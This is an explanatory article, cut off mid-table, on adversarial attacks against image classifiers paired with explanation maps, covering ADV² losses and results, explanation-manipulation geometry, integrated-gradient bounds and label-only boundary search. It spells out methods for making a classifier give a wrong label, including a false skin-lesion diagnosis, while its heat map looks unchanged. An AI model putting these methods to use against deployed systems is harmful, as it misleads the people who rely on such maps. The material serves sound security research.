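# Black-box, class-targeted attacks on image classifiers that explain their decisions

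## Classifiers that explain themselves, and what an outside attacker can see

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "goose" or "tractor". The classifiers discussed here are deep neural networks, which compute the label using millions of learned numbers called parameters. A person can learn almost nothing from reading these parameters about why a particular picture got its label. Researchers have therefore written interpreters, programs that mark the parts of the picture that counted toward the label. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, call a classifier combined with an interpreter an interpretable deep learning system, or IDLS.

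In a well-known type of attack on neural network classifiers, an attacker changes a picture's pixels very slightly, in a pattern computed to make the classifier return a wrong label. A person sees no difference. Against an IDLS, the attacker must also control the interpreter's output, which might otherwise reveal the attack. The attacks covered here do both or, in some cases, falsify only the explanation and leave the label unchanged. Many of the attackers also have no access to the model's parameters.

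### The classifier, the interpreter and the map

In the usual notation, the classifier is a function f, and f(x) = c means that it assigns the picture x to class c. The interpreter is a function g that outputs an attribution map, m = g(x; f). This map is an image-sized grid in which each number measures how much that part of x mattered to f(x). Software normally displays it as a heat map over the picture. The map explains whatever label the classifier gave, even a wrong one, so if f labels a picture of a dog "goose", g returns the map for "goose".

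Such maps are useful for ordinary debugging. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, imagine a dataset in which only the polar bear pictures contain snow. A classifier could then score 100% on polar bears by detecting snow and ignoring the bear. Its accuracy would give no sign of this, but a map would highlight only the snow.

Maps also seemed to offer a way to catch attacks. If someone alters a photograph of a dog so that the classifier returns "goose", the map for "goose" should highlight odd places, because there is no goose in the picture, and a person or a screening program should notice. This works against ordinary attacks. Zhang and colleagues tried projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that uses the classifier's gradient (the rate at which its output changes with each pixel) but takes no account of the interpreter. They found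 its results "easily identifiable" from their maps. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey common in computer security), Noppel and Wressnegger report that progress in explanation methods raised a general expectation that explanations would expose hidden backdoors as well as altered inputs. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) states the auditor's premise as "stable, plausible explanations imply a stable, trustworthy decision".

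The interpreter does its own calculation, separate from the one that produced the label. Noppel and Wressnegger point out that the explanation can therefore diverge from what the model did, and that an attacker can use the difference to make the label and the explanation conflict. Interpreters also disagree with one another when there is no attack. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that every method rests on assumptions that its users rarely see. If interpreters disagree that much about unaltered inputs, an inspector has no single correct map to compare with a suspicious one.

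### Four ways to compute a map

Four interpreters recur in the attack literature: CAM, Grad, MASK and RTS.

CAM, short for class activation mapping, comes from Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. The last convolutional layer of an image network puts out a stack of small grids, and each grid responds to some visual pattern. Write a_k(i, j) for the value of grid k at position (i, j). In the networks that CAM needs, the only steps left after this layer are to pool each grid into one number and to take a weighted sum of those numbers for each class. With w_{k,c} as the weight of grid k for class c, the class score is

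$$S_c = \sum_k w_{k,c} \sum_{i,j} a_k(i,j).$$

Changing the order of the two sums gives the map:

$$m_c(i,j) = \sum_k w_{k,c}\, a_k(i,j), \qquad S_c = \sum_{i,j} m_c(i,j).$$

So CAM splits the class score exactly over the positions in the grid (leaving aside a constant term). If two grids have weights 2 and −1 for "dog", and their values at some position are 0.5 and 0.2, that position contributes 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8 to the dog score. The map is coarse. In two of the networks Zhou and colleagues tested, it measures 14 by 14, and they enlarge it to the size of the picture, so on a 224 by 224 image each number covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels. They had to remove layers from existing networks to make CAM possible, which in most cases lowered classification accuracy by one or two percentage points.

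Grad is simpler. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, take the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel, drop the sign, and keep the largest value over the colour channels h:

$$m_c(i,j) = \max_h \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{ijh}} \right|.$$

A large value marks a pixel where a small change would move the score a lot. Zhang and colleagues use the class probability instead of the raw score, which matters when comparing numbers across papers.

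MASK, from Fong and Vedaldi's *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017), searches for the smallest region of the picture that makes the class score drop sharply when it is blurred or filled with noise or a flat colour. RTS, by Dabkowski and Gal, trains a separate network to predict, in a single pass, a small region that is enough for the classifier to recognise the class and whose removal leaves too little evidence to do so.

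Both of those papers use "black box" in their titles to mean the classifier being explained, not the access a method needs. MASK computes the classifier's gradient over about 300 steps for each picture, Grad computes it once, and CAM reads internal layers. RTS can run without the classifier, but only after training. An outsider who receives only labels therefore cannot run CAM, Grad or MASK directly on the victim. The outsider sees their maps only if the system provides them, and otherwise has to compute substitutes on another model.

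### Small changes, and a map that does not move

An adversarial input x_* is a slightly changed copy of an ordinary input x_∘ that makes the classifier err. When the attacker wants a particular wrong class c_t, the conditions are

$$f(x_*) = c_t \neq f(x_\circ), \qquad \|x_* - x_\circ\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

The second condition, the L-infinity bound, is that no pixel value may change by more than ε. If values run from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.03, all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour picture may change at once, each by up to 0.03. The bound is a proxy for whether a person would notice the change. Other measures exist, and some attacks bend the picture slightly instead of changing pixel values one by one.

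A toy classifier shows how a wrong label can come with an ordinary map. Suppose a picture has two pixels, p and q, and the classifier labels it A when 3p − q is positive and B when it is negative. The picture (0.10, 0.20) scores 0.10, so its label is A. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.05 submits (0.05, 0.25), which scores −0.10, so the label becomes B. The Grad map for A is the absolute value of the gradient of 3p − q, which is (3, 1). The score for B is q − 3p, so its map is also (3, 1).

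The linear classifier is an extreme case. Fong and Vedaldi use it as an objection to Grad, since its gradient is the same for every image and so gives no information about any particular one. Deep networks are not linear, and ordinary attacks on them do change the maps. But the definition of a map does not guarantee that a wrong label will change it visibly, so an attacker can look for inputs where it does not.

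### Kinds of access

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and therefore its gradients. For an IDLS, this access normally includes the interpreter as well. All other attacks are called black-box, a term that covers very different levels of access. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) ranked attackers by knowledge, from those who have the training data and the full network, through those who can query the network as an "oracle", to those who can only collect pairs of inputs and outputs without choosing the inputs.

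The most informative reply an attacker can ordinarily get from a query is a set of class scores, either for all classes or for the top few. The attacker makes small changes to the image and estimates the gradient from how the target class's score changes. A service that returns only the label doesn't reveal these score changes. Label-only attacks usually start from an image that the classifier already assigns to the target class and move it step by step toward the original, checking that the label holds.

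Opinions differ on which of these is the realistic case. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) argues for label-only access because deployed systems rarely expose scores. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 black-box attacks and think that most real services return scores for a few likely classes. They found only one attack designed for that setting. They tried to build a second, but with the top score and 100,000 queries per attack, it mostly did worse than an attack that used only labels. With the methods then available, more information in the reply did not by itself make an attack stronger.

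Some attackers send no queries before the final input. They train a surrogate model on similar data or download one, attack it with full access, and submit the result to the victim in the hope that it transfers. How often it does depends on how similar the two models are. Against an IDLS, the surrogate has to match both the classifier and the interpreter, because the altered image must fool the first and produce the right map in the second. Zhang and colleagues, whose own attack is white-box, suggest copying the classifier through queries and then building a substitute interpreter from the copy. Some attackers also use a surrogate to find a good starting point before querying the victim.

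Suya and colleagues list the replies an attacker might receive, from the label alone to the full set of scores, but they don't include the explanation map that an IDLS is built to return. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, treat this as a problem of terminology. They study privacy attacks, which use explanations to copy models or expose training data, and find that "black-box" is used both for services that return only labels and for those that return the full input gradient. They propose asking separately what the attacker knows about the model and what the interface returns.

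An attacker can learn much more from a gradient than from a label. For a linear model, a single gradient reveals all the weights. In an experiment on handwritten digits that Oksuz and colleagues cite, an attacker needed 10 gradient queries to copy a small network to 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 label queries. A displayed Grad map reveals somewhat less than the gradient itself because it omits the sign of each derivative, and a PGD step uses the sign and discards the size. The map still shows the attacker which pixels to change, but not whether to increase or decrease their values.

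The maps a classifier returns can also guide an attack on the explanation itself. *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes AttaXAI, which changes an image's map using only the returned maps and class probabilities. Withholding the maps would stop this attack but do little against someone who computes maps on a surrogate model, which Oksuz and colleagues list as a separate way to obtain an explanation.

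### Three meanings of "targeted"

In most of the literature, a targeted attack produces a wrong label chosen by the attacker, while an untargeted attack produces any wrong label. Papernot and colleagues add a source/target goal, in which a given input must end up in a given class. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses malware detection to show why both the source and target classes matter in practice. Classifying a malicious program as benign is disastrous, but the reverse error may not matter to anyone.

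Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues (2023) use a stricter definition in *Single-Class Target-Specific Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems*. Their attack, SingleADV, adds one fixed pattern to many pictures. The pattern must change the classifier's label for pictures of one true class, the source class, while pictures of other classes keep their correct labels. In their example, the classifier labels a dog with the pattern as a goose but still labels a tractor and a wolf with the same pattern correctly. This is meant to attract less suspicion than a pattern that makes the classifier label every picture as a goose.

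In the third meaning, the attacker picks a target map. This may be the map of the unaltered picture, so that nothing looks wrong, or an arbitrary shape. The label may change or stay the same. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, distinguishes cases where the explanation changes while the prediction is held fixed from cases where the prediction changes while the explanation stays similar.

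An attack can have any of the three properties without the others. Take a classifier that knows dogs, wolves, tractors and geese.

| What the attack does | Chosen wrong label | One true class only | Chosen map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any picture becomes "goose", and the maps fall where they may | yes | no | no |
| Dogs get some wrong label, no matter which; wolves and tractors keep theirs | no | yes | no |
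| A dog is still "dog", but its map shows a square in the corner | no | no | yes |
| Any picture becomes "goose", and its map looks as it did before | yes | no | yes |
| Dogs become "goose", other classes keep their labels, and the maps look as before | yes | yes | yes |

AttaXAI belongs in the third row and SingleADV in the last. ADV², the white-box attack by Zhang and colleagues, fits the fourth row. Readers cannot tell which row a paper belongs in from the word "targeted" in its title, and success rates in different rows measure different things.

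### Measuring success

Attack success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the number of attempts. Zhang and colleagues compute it only on pictures that the classifier labels correctly before the attack, so that its ordinary mistakes do not count as successes. If an attacker tries to get 100 dog pictures labelled "goose", and the classifier labels 60 "goose", 25 "duck" and 15 "dog", the rate is 60% for a targeted attack, where only "goose" counts as success, and 85% for an untargeted one, where any wrong label does. Papers on universal perturbations, which are fixed patterns added to many inputs, often call the same quantity the fooling ratio.

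Misclassification confidence is the probability that the classifier assigns to the target class. With 1,000 classes, the top label can have a probability of only 0.3. A system that sends doubtful cases to a person would probably stop a picture at 0.3, but would let it through at 0.99.

For maps the usual measure is intersection over union, or IoU. It compares the attacked picture's map m with a reference map, generally that of the unaltered picture, m_∘. The maps hold continuous values, so the evaluator first picks a threshold and keeps only the cells above it. With O(m) for the cells that remain,

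$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|O(m) \cap O(m_\circ)|}{|O(m) \cup O(m_\circ)|}.$$

The score is 1 when the two sets of cells are identical and 0 when they share none. Zhang and colleagues count a map as plausible when its IoU with the unaltered map is above 0.5, a convention from object detection.

The threshold has a strong effect on the result. Here are two 4 by 4 maps, each with a maximum of 1.0:

| Row | Unaltered picture | Attacked picture |
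|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.7, 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.9, 1.0, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.4, 1.0, 0.9, 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.7, 0.6, 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.0, 0.0 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.0, 0.0 |

The brightest area has moved one column to the right. To draw boxes around objects, Zhou and colleagues keep everything above 20% of a map's maximum, which here means above 0.2. In the unaltered map, nine cells are above this threshold (the first three columns of the top three rows). In the attacked map, the same nine are above it, plus the cell at the right-hand end of row 2. The intersection is 9 cells and the union is 10, so the IoU is 0.90.

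Dabkowski and Gal threshold their maps at 0.5 for the same kind of task. At that threshold, the unaltered map keeps six cells, in columns 1 and 2, and the attacked map keeps six, in columns 2 and 3. They share only the three cells in column 2, out of nine in the union, so the IoU is 3/9, or 0.33. The same pair of maps easily passes the plausibility rule at one threshold and fails it at the other, so an IoU score means little without its threshold.

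Some evaluations also report the L1 distance, which needs no threshold. It is the sum of the absolute differences between the two maps, divided by the number of cells. For this pair it is 2.6/16, or about 0.16. Neither the L1 distance nor the IoU measures whether a person would notice the shift. Both compare the attacked map with the map of the unaltered picture, which a person inspecting a suspicious input does not have.

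## The white-box attack that set the pattern: ADV²

Zhang and colleagues presented ADV² at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2020 as the first systematic study of how to attack a classifier and its interpreter together. Because the attack is white-box, its results show roughly what an attacker with access to the model's internals can achieve, which makes them the natural baseline for black-box attacks. Later attacks, including AdvEdge, reuse ADV²'s loss function.

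### One loss with two terms

The attacker starts with an ordinary picture x_∘ and chooses a target class c_t and a target map m_t. Ideally the altered picture would satisfy f(x) = c_t and g(x; f) = m_t exactly. Both functions are too non-linear for anyone to solve these equations directly, so Zhang and colleagues minimise a sum of two penalties instead:

$$\min_x \; \ell_{prd}(f(x), c_t) + \lambda\, \ell_{int}(g(x; f), m_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - x_\circ\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

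The prediction loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives the target class. It is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.01 at 0.99. The interpretation loss is the sum of squared differences between the current map and the target map. The total loss is the prediction loss plus λ times the interpretation loss. At λ = 0.007, the value used against Grad, raising the target probability from 0.5 to 0.99 lowers the total as long as the interpretation loss grows by less than about 98. Against CAM, λ was 0.204 in the main experiments, which reduces that limit to about 3.3.

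The attack then repeats a projected gradient step, with ℓ_adv standing for the whole sum:

$$x^{(i+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(i)} - \alpha\, \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x \ell_{adv}(x^{(i)})\right)\right).$$

The gradient gives the direction in which to move each pixel value, and the sign function discards the gradient's size, so each value moves by α = 1/255, one brightness level in an ordinary image file. The projection Π keeps each value within ε = 0.031 of the original.

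ADV² adds one term, the map term, to PGD. Zhang and colleagues ran it for 800 to 1,200 steps per picture, depending on the interpreter. Using both terms from the start was slow. They got faster results by first running several hundred steps of ordinary PGD to find a picture the classifier mislabels, then adding the map term.

### Where the plain gradient step fails

The attack needs no special changes for CAM, because CAM's map is a weighted sum of grids inside the network and the attacker can differentiate it with respect to the pixels like any other output. Grad, RTS and MASK were each harder to attack.

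The difficulty with Grad comes from the ReLU, a function that returns its input when positive and zero otherwise. Most image networks use it. Take a two-pixel classifier with the class score

$$S(p, q) = p + q + \mathrm{ReLU}(2p - 2q).$$

When p is larger than q, the score equals 3p − q and the Grad map is (3, 1). When q is larger, the score equals p + q and the map is (1, 1). Suppose an attacker has a picture with the first map and wants the second. A small move in any direction leaves the map at exactly (3, 1), so the gradient of the interpretation loss is zero and gives the attacker no direction in which to move the pixels. Large ReLU networks have the same problem, because changing a Grad map by gradient descent requires the second derivatives of the class score, which are zero almost everywhere.

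Zhang and colleagues get around this by replacing the derivative of the ReLU, which jumps from 0 to 1, with a smoother function when they compute the attack's gradients:

$$h(z) = \begin{cases} 1 + z/\sqrt{z^2 + \tau} & z < 0 \\ z/\sqrt{z^2 + \tau} & z \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

With τ = 0.0001, h is about 0.98 at z = 0.05 and about 0.02 at z = −0.05, close to the true values of 1 and 0. But h always has some slope, which gives the attacker a direction to follow. The victim's network doesn't change. In the ADV² tests, h worked much better than the unsmoothed derivative or a sigmoid, the standard S-shaped curve.

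Attacks on Grad could also stall once the classifier assigned the target class a probability of 1, because the gradient of the prediction loss then vanished too. Zhang and colleagues therefore aim for a probability slightly below 1, which they draw at random from between 0.95 and 1 at first and from a narrower range later.

RTS predicts its map with a separate network, whose first stage, the encoder, turns the picture into internal features. Matching only the final map often failed. ADV² fixed this by adding a third penalty, on the difference between the encoder's output for the altered picture and its output for the target class.

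MASK is the hardest to attack because its map is itself the result of a search. For each picture x, MASK looks for the map that minimises its own objective, ℓ_map(m; x). The attack is thus one optimisation inside another:

$$\min_x \; \ell_{adv}(x, m_*(x)) \quad \text{where} \quad m_*(x) = \arg\min_m \ell_{map}(m; x).$$

Solving this exactly would mean rerunning MASK after every change to the picture. At about 300 steps per MASK run and 1,000 changes, one attack would take some 300,000 inner steps. Zhang and colleagues instead keep a running estimate of the map and alternate between two updates. They first improve the estimate for the current picture with a few gradient steps. Then they calculate where a further step would take it,

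$$m - \xi \nabla_m \ell_{map}(m; x),$$

and change the picture to bring this predicted map closer to the target. The prediction depends on x, so it has a usable gradient with respect to the pixels. The estimate drifts away from what MASK would really return, and every 50 rounds they run MASK properly and start again from its answer.

### Results on ImageNet and on skin lesions

The main experiments used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and two classifiers, ResNet-50 (77.15% accuracy) and DenseNet-169 (77.92%). For each classifier, Zhang and colleagues drew 1,000 test pictures that it labelled correctly and picked target classes at random. They used the map of each unaltered picture as the target map.

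The table gives the results on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, in that order. The distances are average L1 distances per pixel between the attacked and unaltered maps.

| Interpreter | ADV² success rate | Map distance, PGD | Map distance, ADV² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad | 100%, 100% | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.04, 0.05 |
| CAM | 100%, 100% | 0.22, 0.31 | 0.05, 0.04 |
| MASK | 98%, 96% | 0.28, 0.27 | 0.09, 0.09 |
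| RTS | 100%, 100% | 0.22, 0.26 | 0.01, 0.02 |

Ordinary PGD, which ignores the map, also reached 100% on ResNet-50, so controlling the explanation barely reduced the attacker's success at producing wrong labels. The classifiers assigned these labels an average confidence of at least 0.98 in every combination.

The average IoU with the unaltered map was above 0.5 for all four interpreters, which meets the paper's criterion for a plausible map. On ResNet-50, it was 0.65 for MASK and 0.93 for RTS, compared with 0.21 and 0.29 under PGD. These scores are hard to judge because Zhang and colleagues do not give the threshold they used to convert the maps to black and white. The RTS score is the most reliable of the four because RTS maps are already close to black and white. Zhang and colleagues also call the attacked maps "perceptually indistinguishable" from the originals, but they judged this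 themselves from sample pictures and did not ask anyone else to tell the maps apart.

Grad had the lowest IoU scores, and ADV² improved on PGD least there. The improvement was smaller partly because PGD disturbs Grad maps less. On ResNet-50, PGD's distance is 0.10 for Grad, under half its distance for each of the other three interpreters.

The attack also had a 100% success rate against Grad-CAM, a relative of CAM that takes its weights from gradients and so needs no changes to the network. The map distance was 0.07, compared with 0.22 under PGD. Zhang and colleagues built another version that bends the picture slightly instead of changing pixel values. This version also kept the maps much closer to the originals than a bending attack that didn't take the maps into account, although it was less effective against MASK than against the other interpreters. They also adapted ADV² to evade feature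 squeezing, a detector that compares the labels of a picture before and after simplifying it.

For a case closer to real use, they attacked a classifier that had come second in a 2018 skin-lesion competition and sorts images into seven diagnoses with a weighted accuracy of 82.27%. The attacked maps had IoU scores above 0.62 on all four interpreters. The distances were again small, from 0.02 for RTS to 0.08 for MASK, compared with 0.15 to 0.25 for PGD. A doctor who used such a map to check a diagnosis would see the same region highlighted but a different disease named. Zhang and colleagues evaluated only how well the attack preserved the maps and reported no separate success rate for the false diagnoses.

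### Maps chosen at random

Keeping the old map might be easy simply because the dog is still in the picture and the interpreter highlights it whatever the label. Two further experiments on ResNet-50 test this by using target maps unrelated to the picture.

In one, the target map was a rectangle or circle of random shape, angle and position, with ones inside and zeros outside. The attack still produced the chosen label in 99 to 100% of cases. The maps moved as well, though unevenly:

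| Interpreter | Distance from the original map | Distance from the random patch |
|---|---|---|
| Grad | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| MASK | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| RTS | 0.49 | 0.07 |

ADV² controls the CAM and RTS maps almost completely. Its control over the Grad map is much weaker, since the attacked map is only somewhat closer to the patch than to the original.

In the other experiment, the target map came from an ordinary picture of some third class. For example, a picture of a dog might get the label "goose" and the map of a tractor. The attack changed the label 100% of the time on every interpreter, and the maps closely resembled those of the third class. So an attacker with access to the parameters can choose the label and the map more or less independently.

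### The prediction-interpretation gap

Zhang and colleagues call this independence the prediction-interpretation gap. The interpreter describes only part of what the classifier does, which leaves room to change the label without changing the description. As to why the gap exists, they openly speculate. Each interpreter follows one aspect of the network: Grad its gradient, CAM its last internal layer, MASK the response of the output to edits of the input. An attacker has to keep only that one aspect looking normal. (They also tried to narrow the gap by training an interpreter on attacked pictures, a defence they call adversarial interpretation distillation.)

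The random-map experiments show that the gap exists, but they also fit other explanations. One is that the attacker can adjust 150,528 numbers in a colour picture, while a CAM map contains at most a few hundred independent values before enlargement, which leaves the attacker a great deal of freedom. A Grad map has a value for every pixel position, so it leaves less freedom, and the attacker had the least control over Grad maps. Zhang and colleagues argue instead that Grad resists because the attack uses the gradient to change the label, which makes it hard to keep the gradient as it was. Their experiments don't separate these two explanations.

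### Why a map can move while the prediction stays

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues had given a geometric explanation the year before, in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019). They studied attacks that change only the map. They minimised the squared distance to a target map plus a penalty for any change in the classifier's output. In one example, a picture of a dog keeps its label and gets the map of a cat. In another, the map shows the words "this explanation was manipulated".

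They used the gradients of VGG-16 to attack 100 pictures for each of six interpreters. Like Zhang and colleagues, they had to work around the flat derivatives of the ReLU. During the attack, they replaced it with softplus, a smooth curve that approaches the ReLU as a parameter β grows, and then tested the resulting pictures on the original network. The network's label stayed the same for every picture. The median change in the output was about 0.001, and the maps closely resembled their targets. Results were similar on three other convolutional networks. Newer architectures may be no safer, since *eXIAA* (2025), an attack on explanations, was more effective on a vision transformer than on a ResNet-18.

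In a two-pixel example, all images with the same class score lie on a curve, like a contour line on a map. The gradient is perpendicular to this curve at every point. Moving along the curve therefore leaves the score unchanged but can turn the gradient, and the more sharply the curve bends, the more the gradient turns over a given distance.

On a circular contour of radius 5, a walk of 0.05 turns the gradient by 0.01 radians, or about half a degree. On a circle of radius 0.05, the same walk turns it by 1 radian, or 57 degrees. With more pixels the contour becomes a surface, and Dombrowski and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for networks with softplus:

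$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{max}|\, d_g(p, p_0) \le \beta\, C\, d_g(p, p_0).$$

Here h is the gradient scaled to length 1, p and p_0 are two nearby pictures with the same score, and d_g is the length of the shortest path between them along the surface. λ_max is the surface's greatest curvature nearby, and C depends on the network's weights. If the surface is crumpled, two pictures can be close in a straight line but far apart along the surface, so their maps may be very different.

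As β grows, softplus turns into the ReLU and the bound becomes infinite. This fits the shape of ReLU networks, whose contours consist of flat pieces joined at kinks. Sarpong and Commey note that because the prediction is piecewise linear, the gradient map is piecewise constant and jumps at the joins. The two-pixel classifier from the discussion of Grad shows such a jump. Moving the input from (0.101, 0.099) to (0.1015, 0.1025) changes neither pixel by more than 0.0035 and leaves the score at 0.204, but the map changes from (3, 1) to (1, 1).

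The theorem sets an upper limit on how much a map can change, but it does not prove that large changes are always possible. The evidence for that comes from the experiments. The theorem also covers only the gradient map (Grad), where ADV² performed worst, and not CAM or RTS, where it had its best results. And being able to change the map while keeping the prediction fixed does not mean an attacker can change the prediction while keeping the map fixed. The geometry and the gap are better read as partial explanations of different halves of the problem.

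*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) takes the geometric argument further. Natural pictures fill only a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values, and training data constrains the classifier on that surface but very little around it. Suppose two pixels p and q are equal in every real picture. Then the scores 2p, 2q and 3p − q agree on all real pictures, but their Grad maps are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (3, −1). The paper proves that the derivatives pointing away from the surface can take any values without changing any prediction on it, so even perfect accuracy on real data leaves much of a gradient map undetermined.

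### A bound on integrated gradients

There is also a theoretical argument in the opposite direction, that some interpreters must reveal an attack. Zhang and colleagues make it for integrated gradients, or IG. This interpreter compares the picture with a baseline picture x̄, often plain black, and adds up the gradient along the straight line between them:

$$m_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\bar{x} + t(x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\, dt.$$

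Averaging gradients along a path helps when the gradient at the picture itself is misleading. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), with x = 1 and a baseline of 0. The function rises by 0.993 from the baseline but is almost flat at x = 1, with a gradient of only 0.034. The feature would look nearly irrelevant under Grad, but its IG value is the full 0.993. The values in an IG map always add up to f(x) − f(x̄), a property called completeness.

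Proposition 1 in the ADV² paper uses this kind of accounting. Let f be the probability of the positive class in a two-class problem, and let the attacker push a negative picture x_∘ to a positive x_*. The proposition is that the rise in probability can't exceed the total change in the map:

$$f(x_*) - f(x_\circ) \le \|\Delta m\|_1.$$

Here Δm is the IG map of x_* with x_∘ as the baseline. Its values add up to the rise in probability, so that rise cannot be larger than the sum of their absolute values.

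Take two pixels, measured as differences from mid-grey, and suppose that near grey the probability is

$$f(p, q) = 0.5 + 30p + 10q.$$

The original picture is (−0.01, −0.01), with a probability of 0.1. The attacker submits (0.01, 0.01), with a probability of 0.9. Each pixel moves by 0.02, within ADV²'s limit. The contributions are 30 × 0.02 = 0.6 and 10 × 0.02 = 0.2, so both sides of the inequality equal 0.8. If the two pixels move in opposite directions, from (−0.01, 0.01) to (0.01, −0.01), the contributions are 0.6 and −0.2. The probability then rises by only 0.4, but the total map change is still 0.8.

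Zhang and colleagues conclude that a confident wrong label requires a large change in the map. Their argument is weakest in its choice of baseline, because it uses x_∘ in place of the fixed baseline that a real interpreter would have. This assumes that the contributions to the step from x_∘ to x_* match the difference between the two maps a person would see. They match exactly in a linear model but can differ from pixel to pixel in a nonlinear one. Completeness still makes the totals agree, so the inequality holds as long as both maps explain the same class.

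In an IDLS, the maps shown before and after an attack usually explain different labels, because the interpreter explains whichever label the classifier gave. In the first example, with mid-grey as the baseline, the label before the attack is "negative", which has probability 1 − f and the IG map (0.3, 0.1). After the attack the label is "positive", and its map is also (0.3, 0.1). The person at the screen therefore sees no change in the map, although the proposition guarantees a change of at least 0.8 when both maps explain the same label.

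Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that even where the bound applies, it may be too loose to matter. It limits the total change over the whole map, and a total of 0.8 averages 0.000016 per position over the 50,176 positions of a 224 by 224 picture. An attacker might also use methods that depend less on the gradient. And the bound doesn't restrict how the change is arranged within the map. Dombrowski and colleagues redrew the maps of six interpreters, including IG, while the output stayed nearly constant.

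The argument does not extend to Grad, though Zhang and colleagues suggest that it applies to Grad and other gradient-based interpreters. Grad has no completeness property, and for a linear classifier its map is the same on both sides of the decision boundary.

### Guessing the interpreter

So far the attacker has known which interpreter the system runs, but an outsider may have to guess. Zhang and colleagues tested how a wrong guess affects the attack by making pictures on ResNet-50 for one interpreter, then computing the pictures' maps with another. The table gives the average L1 distance from the unaltered picture's map, so lower is better for the attacker.

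| Interpreter the system runs | Picture made for Grad | Picture made for CAM | Picture made for MASK | Picture made for RTS | Picture made by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| RTS | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

If the attacker guesses the interpreter correctly, the distances are 0.01 to 0.09. If the guess is wrong, most of the benefit disappears, and the maps are often about as suspicious as those from PGD. Zhang and colleagues think this low transfer supports their view that each interpreter follows a different aspect of the network. The low transfer also led them to suggest running several interpreters at once as a defence.

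The failures vary with the interpreter the pictures were made for, though. Pictures made for CAM did better than PGD on all three of the other interpreters (on RTS, for example, 0.13 against 0.22), so an attacker with no information about the interpreter would do best to assume CAM. Assuming MASK would be a mistake, since pictures made for MASK did worse than PGD on every interpreter but MASK itself. Their score of 0.74 when interpreted by RTS is more than twice any other figure in the table. Zhang and colleagues don't comment on it, and nothing else in their results explains it.

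These numbers also come from easier conditions than an outsider would face. Every picture in the table was made with the victim's own classifier, so only the interpreter differed from the victim's. An outsider working from a surrogate may have the wrong classifier as well.

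## Reaching a chosen class from labels alone: the Dual Black-box Adversarial Attack

An attacker without a good surrogate can query the victim. If the victim returns only a label, each reply shows only whether the picture counts as "goose" yet. In *Towards Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Interpretable Deep Learning Systems*, Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2022) describe what they call the first attack on an IDLS under these conditions, the Dual Black-box Adversarial Attack (DBAA). Their abstract gives few details, but label-only search in general is well understood, and how it works explains why keeping the map intact is difficult.

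### Searching along the boundary

To make a classifier label a dog picture "goose", most label-only targeted attacks start from a goose picture and move it toward the dog picture. They do this because an attacker without gradients cannot push the dog picture toward "goose" as PGD does. The classifier still returns "dog" after almost any small change, so the attacker learns nothing from the reply.

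The Boundary Attack of 2017 did this with random steps, keeping a step if the label was still "goose" and discarding it otherwise. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, noticed that the discarded steps are also informative, because a step that loses the label shows which way the boundary lies. Their attack repeats three operations.

It first runs a binary search on the line between the current picture and the dog picture, halving the interval until it has a point where the label is about to change. It then sends B probes from that point x_t, each a tiny move of length δ in a random direction u_b. With φ = 1 when the reply is "goose" and φ = −1 when it is anything else, the average

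$$v = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \varphi(x_t + \delta u_b)\, u_b$$

estimates the direction in which the picture becomes more goose-like fastest. Finally the attack steps in that direction, away from the boundary and into goose territory. If the step overshoots and loses the label, the attack halves it until the label returns. The next binary search pulls the picture back toward the dog, usually to a point closer than the last one.

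### One round with two pixels

Suppose a picture has two pixels, p and q, and the classifier returns "goose" when 0.6p + 0.8q is above 0.58 and "dog" otherwise. The attacker doesn't know this rule. The dog picture is (0.20, 0.20), and the attacker also has a goose picture, (0.90, 0.30). The straight-line distance between the two pictures is 0.71.

The binary search finds the boundary 60% of the way from the dog to the goose, at (0.62, 0.26), which is 0.42 from the dog. Four probes of length 0.05 then give these replies:

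| Direction of probe | Picture sent | Reply | Term in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
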